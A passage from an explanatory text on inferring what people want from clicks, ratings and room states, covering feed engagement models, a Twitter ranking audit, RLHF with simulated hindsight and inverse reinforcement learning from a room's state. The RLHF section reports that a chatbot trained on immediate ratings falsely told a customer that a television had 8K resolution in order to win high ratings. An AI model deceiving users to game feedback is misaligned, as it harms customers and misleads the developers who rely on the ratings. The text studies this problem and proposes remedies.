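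A planner can use Sugden's criterion to decide what to provide, but an observer can't use it to infer what Joe wants. If the critics are right about Joe, he may have no lasting preference between cake and fruit. He can still have a goal at a particular moment. When he reaches for the cake, he is trying to get it, and an observer can usually infer that correctly. But the observer shouldn't conclude that he would also have reached for the cake if it had been at the back of the counter. A friend bringing him dessert could bring both and let him choose.

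## Clicks, ratings and the state of a room as evidence of what people want

A website with millions of users can't show everyone everything, so it has to choose what goes at the top of each person's screen, usually based on what that person has clicked on before. Chatbot developers rely on users' ratings, and some robotics researchers have tried to infer what people want from how they left a room. These methods all depend on the premises of control, understanding, competent choice and aim, but they don't all fail on the same premise.

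### Time spent on a feed

Sites often treat *engagement* (clicks, likes, replies and time spent) as a sign that users want more of the same. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) ask what happens when a site does this with the sole aim of making its users happy. They compare the site to a party host who sees that a guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may refill the bowl even though the guest was hoping someone would take it away. Refilling it might have been fine if the bowl had held salad.

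Kleinberg and colleagues model a user as an impulsive self and a reflective self who share a feed that shows one item at a time. After each item, the impulsive self goes straight on to the next with probability p, which they call the *moreishness* of the content. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to leave. The reflective self gets an average value v from each item while it is still interested, and it stays interested after each item with probability q. It also gives up W for each item, the value of doing something else instead.

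A visit therefore has two phases. The reflective self is interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. It then wants to leave, but the impulsive self keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of those costs W. Adding the phases gives

expected number of items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The reflective self also decides whether to open the site at all, and stays away if the expected benefit is negative. Suppose an item is worth 1.5 and doing something else is worth 1:

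| Feed | p | q | Items viewed | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.9 | 11 | 4 |
| Much more moreish | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| As moreish as the user will put up with | 0.833 | 0.9 | 15 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.929 | 14 | 7 |

Two of these feeds keep the user for 14 items, but one is worth seven times as much to the user as the other. A site that only counts items can't tell them apart. If it keeps making the feed more moreish because engagement keeps rising, the user will eventually get nothing out of visiting. After one more increase, the user quits and the count drops from 15 to 0. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why some very heavy users suddenly delete their accounts.

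Content that is more moreish isn't always worse for the user, since it may also be more enjoyable. If the value of an item rises by 0.4 × p, the benefit in this example climbs from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls to zero when p is about 0.9. Engagement rises throughout, so it is a good guide to the user's benefit only until p reaches 0.5.

A site that treats a long visit as a sign of strong preference assumes that the user chooses competently at every item, which is false in the second phase. The decision to visit is better evidence, because the reflective self makes that decision in the model. It shows that the user expects to get at least as much from the site as from doing something else, though not how much more. Real people presumably open apps on impulse too, which would weaken this evidence.

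In their model, Kleinberg and colleagues also make a normative assumption by counting the reflective self's wishes as what the user actually wants. Infante and colleagues would probably object, as they did when Hausman trusted Joe's regret at the mirror over his enjoyment in the cafeteria.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether engagement on a real site matches what people want by auditing the ranking used by Twitter, now called X. The ranking predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for at least two minutes. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets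 from the accounts each person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

Overall, participants wanted the tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement-based ranking slightly more than the most recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they wanted its political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. They also thought that the people who wrote the tweets it chose were angrier (0.47 standard deviations, or 0.75 for political tweets alone) and more hostile to the other political side (0.24). In Twitter's own experiments, people had spent more time on the site with this ranking than with tweets in chronological order. The ranking therefore seems to have held people's attention with political tweets they would rather not have seen. The small overall gain suggests that engagement still contains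 some information about what people want.

Milli and colleagues also built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets the person most wanted out of the twenty or so collected. These feeds were less angry and less partisan, mainly because they had fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. People might have welcomed polite tweets from their opponents, but the pool was small and the engagement ranking had picked about half of it. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall, and some may have got tired of answering questions about twenty tweets.

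Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, examined which kinds of engagement mislead about what people want. They asked 715 American users of X about their values, such as caring for others or respecting tradition, and used a language model to label the values in the posts on those users' feeds. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match their own values, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the values that the ranking promoted were slightly negatively correlated with theirs (−0.15 on average). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

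Likes and reposts matched people's values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. Replies did not, with correlations of −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans. An obvious reason is that people often reply to disagree. Someone who writes an angry reply acts deliberately, understands the post and may argue well, but they want to rebut the post, not see more like it. Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement that Epstein and colleagues recorded, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The ranking may therefore show people more posts they want to argue with. This explanation fits the correlations, but nobody has yet tested it by changing the weights, and the data on individual engagement came from only 149 people.

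### Ratings that people give too early

Many chatbot developers use *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People rate or compare a chatbot's answers, a second program learns to predict their judgements, and the developers train the chatbot to produce answers that this program scores highly. Rating an answer takes more thought than scrolling to the next post, so it is safer to assume that raters choose competently. But they may not understand what they are choosing, because they usually rate advice before they find out how it turns out.

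Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, call such a rating *foresight* feedback because it depends on what the rater expects to happen. The chatbot's answer influences that expectation. If the chatbot falsely promises a good result and the rater believes it, the answer gets a good rating, and training on that rating makes false promises more common.

They tested this with a simulated shop. In one of their examples, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and would like the cheapest one that has it. Only the chatbot can see the specifications:

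| Television | Price | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1,860 | 8K |
| B | $1,010 | Not specified |
| C | $1,438 | 8K |

A chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the customer that B had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it. Liang and colleagues score a purchase as −1 if the item doesn't meet the customer's requirement. Otherwise, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price paid, so C scores 1 and A scores 1,438 ÷ 1,860 ≈ 0.77. Buying nothing scores 0.

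In the main simulations, a large language model played the customers and gave the ratings. After training on immediate ratings, a small chatbot got top marks from nearly every customer, but the average purchase score was −0.71. No purchase can score below −1, so at least 71% of the customers must have bought something unsuitable.

The proposed remedy is to show raters the consequences before they judge the advice. Waiting for real consequences could be slow or harmful, so a language model simulates what the customer does next and how it turns out. With this *hindsight* feedback, the average purchase score rose to 0.18. The simulation doesn't have to be perfect, as long as the chatbot's claims don't affect it, because raising false hopes then doesn't improve the chatbot's ratings. When Liang and colleagues simulated the consequences with the small chatbot's own model, which was less accurate,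 the score was still 0.12.

Two hundred people then shopped with one of two chatbots, using prewritten answers. They rated the chatbot, learned whether anything they had bought met the requirement, and rated it again. Buyers could also return the item, which counted as regret.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Rating out of 5, before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
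| Rating out of 5, after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the first row would have had no reason to switch to the second chatbot. The study used only ten shopping scenarios and small models that are now old. The researchers also told participants what they needed to buy so that the purchases could be scored, so the study can't show how well hindsight works for people who aren't sure what they want.

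Seeing the consequences of a purchase may not reveal that there was a better option. In another example, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but a chatbot trained on simulated consequences recommended the $950 one as the only suitable model. The customer would find out that the racks were adjustable but not that a cheaper machine had them too, and so would have no reason to complain, although the purchase scores 770 ÷ 950 ≈ 0.81. Liang and colleagues got better results when the rater learned about all the options, though in real life people rarely do.

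The customer's goal, an 8K television at the lowest price, stays the same once the outcome is known, and hindsight corrects only the belief about whether the purchase achieved it. Hindsight relabeling instead changes the goal to fit the outcome, which can create an error. Applied to the same purchase, it would record that the customer wanted a $1,010 television of unspecified resolution, and would treat the chatbot's bad advice as an example of good service.

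Rating after the outcome also risks the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey found. If television C breaks down in its first week, the customer may blame the chatbot even though its advice was sound. Luck hardly mattered in the simulated shop, because a television either had 8K resolution or didn't. For advice about investments or surgery, raters would probably need to see many simulated outcomes of the same advice, so that good and bad luck could average out.

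*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) proposes collecting people's judgements of a chatbot over a longer period, because some consequences take time to appear and people's views change. This would help when the first rating rests on a false belief. It won't always show which judgement to trust, as when a woman plans to give birth without anaesthetic and then asks for it.

### What an intact vase shows

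Clicks and ratings at least record something a person did. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) try to infer what someone wants from a single state of a room, without seeing any of the actions that led to it. In their main example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to tell it not to break the vase on the way. The robot can see that the vase is intact. Alice has been walking around the room, and many routes would have broken the vase, so she has probably been taking care to avoid it.

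The algorithm assumes that Alice has acted in the room for a certain number of steps, and that she usually picks actions that serve her goals, with some noise. For each possible reward function, it adds up the probabilities of all the histories that end in the state the robot sees:

P(state | reward function) = sum of P(history | reward function) over every history that ends in that state.

It then looks for the reward function that makes the observed state most likely, and adds that function to Alice's instructions. This is inverse reinforcement learning with nearly all of the behaviour missing, so the inferred reward depends more on the assumptions.

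A simplified case shows how much depends on the assumed history. Suppose there are two routes across the room, one of which knocks over the vase. Alice takes the safe route 99% of the time if she cares about the vase, and picks a route at random if she doesn't. The robot starts out thinking she is equally likely to care or not.

| Times Alice has crossed the room | Chance the vase is intact if she doesn't care | Chance it is intact if she cares | Probability that she cares |
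|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 99% | 66% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 90% | 99.9% |

The vase looks the same in every row. If Alice inherited the house last week and has never been in this room, the vase is no evidence of what she wants. A robot that assumed she had crossed the room ten times would still be almost certain that she cared about the vase. The premise of control fails here because the vase is intact through neglect, not because of anything Alice did.

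Shah and colleagues tested what happens when the algorithm assumes the wrong number of steps. When it assumed too few, it was unsure what Alice wanted. Assuming too many did no harm in the room with the vase, but Alice really did care about the vase in that test, so overconfidence could not show up as a mistake. Assuming too many steps did cause trouble in a test where Alice had put two apples in a basket and the robot had to infer that she wanted more. If the robot assumed she had been collecting apples for 100 steps, finding only two suggested that she wasn't very interested in them.

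The algorithm handles things that change on their own better, if it knows how they change. In another test, a toy train ran round a track and would break if the robot stepped on it. The algorithm learned not to break the train, but it put no value on where the train was, since the train would have been moving whatever Alice wanted. A simpler method that penalised any change from the original state broke the train at once, because that kept it in the same place.

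Dust is a harder case. An algorithm whose model includes dust settling by itself won't infer that Alice put it on the shelf, but it will infer that she doesn't much mind it, because she could have wiped it off and didn't. But she may not have noticed the dust, or she may mind it a lot and keep putting the job off, which would be a failure of competent choice.

Side effects can also look like goals. In the vase test, the algorithm put a small positive value on walking on carpets, because most routes to Alice's door crossed them. In a version of the train test where the train needed batteries, the train was running and one of two batteries was missing. The algorithm inferred that Alice wanted the train to run and also that she disliked having batteries. She used up the battery only to run the train, but the room would look the same if she had also disliked having batteries.

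The method can also miss things that people care about. When the vase stood far from any route Alice was likely to take, the algorithm could infer almost nothing from its survival, and the robot went straight through it. The robot did avoid the vase when it wasn't given Alice's starting point, because the algorithm then included some routes on which she would have had to go round it. Shah and colleagues also point out that people want air with oxygen in it, but the algorithm would never infer this, because the oxygen isn't there as a result of anything people did.

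These tests took place in small simulated grids, and the researchers told the algorithm how everything in them worked. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) removed some of these limits by training networks to work backwards from a state to the actions that probably led to it. The resulting program could reproduce a particular skill in a physics simulator from one snapshot. But the snapshot came from an agent that performed the skill as well as possible, so its control over the outcome and its competence were guaranteed, as they would not be for the people who use a real kitchen.

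Real rooms also reflect several motives at once. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (Meng and Carreno-Medrano, 2025) describes people's arrangements of household objects using four reasons: an object fits well in a space, it is easy to reach, it is near other things for the same task, or it is where most people would expect it. A planning program that used participants' own weights for these reasons produced arrangements close to theirs. None of the four covers objects left somewhere through neglect, such as a moving box in the hall that nobody has unpacked.

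Software now changes people's surroundings too, so a device's owner may not have chosen its current state. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) tested how AI agents handle what users leave unsaid. In one case, a user asked an agent to reduce the motion effects on a device for a video-editing session. Agents changed the setting but made no plan to change it back afterwards. Across ten models, agents made no such plan in 64% of requests that implied a time limit. Another program that later inspected the device might wrongly infer a lasting preference from the leftover setting.

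### Better questions, combined evidence and uncertainty

One response to these problems is to ask people more informative questions. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) showed young adults a mock feed of eight posts and recorded which ones they engaged with. It also asked them to divide a budget of coins among the posts according to how much they wanted to see similar ones. Because people can spend each coin only once, their choices also show what matters more to them. A survey like the one Milli and colleagues used lacks this information when someone says yes to every tweet. The study recorded a gap when someone engaged with low-quality news but had given that kind of content one coin or none. Someone still had to judge which news was low quality, independently of the participants' choices.

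Ratings can be more informative too. *Feedback by Design* (2026) notes that developers mostly train chatbots on coarse signals, such as a thumbs up or down for a whole answer. Its interface lets users highlight a passage and say what is wrong with it. This would help a user who liked most of an answer, but it would not have helped the customer who bought television B, who didn't yet know anything was wrong.

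Another response is to combine several kinds of evidence. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats ratings, demonstrations and even the state of a room as noisy choices, so that one program can learn from all of them. For example, a carpet with no footprints on it suggests that people have been avoiding it. The carpet might instead be new, but a robot could look for other evidence. Suppose the robot has seen Alice warn a visitor about the vase, which she would be three times as likely to do if she cared about it than if she didn't. One safe crossing had already about doubled the odds that she cared. Together, the crossing and the warning multiply the odds by about six, which raises the probability from 50% to 86%.

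Multiplying like this is valid only if the two pieces of evidence don't share an error. Ana's arrivals at the bakery did share one during the roadworks. The misled customer bought television B and rated the chatbot highly because of the same false belief, so the purchase and the rating together show little more than either does alone. Combining a purchase with a later return would be more useful, because by then the customer has seen the television.

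A program can also avoid settling on a single goal. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) deals with people who are still learning what they like and so may not yet choose well. Its program re-estimates the person's reward function at each step. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (2026) describes a robot that infers where things go from a partly tidied room. The robot can decline to place an object, whereas earlier methods assumed that every object belonged somewhere on the furniture in front of the robot.

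Uncertainty is useful because it lets a robot weigh the cost of being wrong. Suppose that going round the vase costs Alice 1 point in delay, a broken vase costs her 20 if she cares about it, and a question costs her 0.5 in annoyance. If the robot asks, it goes round only when she says that she cares. The expected costs are:

| Probability that she cares | Go straight through | Go round | Ask first |
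|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.20 | 1 | 0.51 |
| 10% | 2 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 66% | 13.20 | 1 | 1.16 |

If there is a 10% chance that Alice cares about the vase, the robot should ask her, even though she probably doesn't care. At 66% it should go around the vase, though it is still far from certain. A robot that kept only the most likely goal would break the vase in the first two cases. Shah and colleagues' main algorithm also keeps only one estimate, because a version that kept the whole range was slower and noisier. They suggest that when the state of the room conflicts with Alice's instructions, the robot could point out the conflict and ask what she wants.
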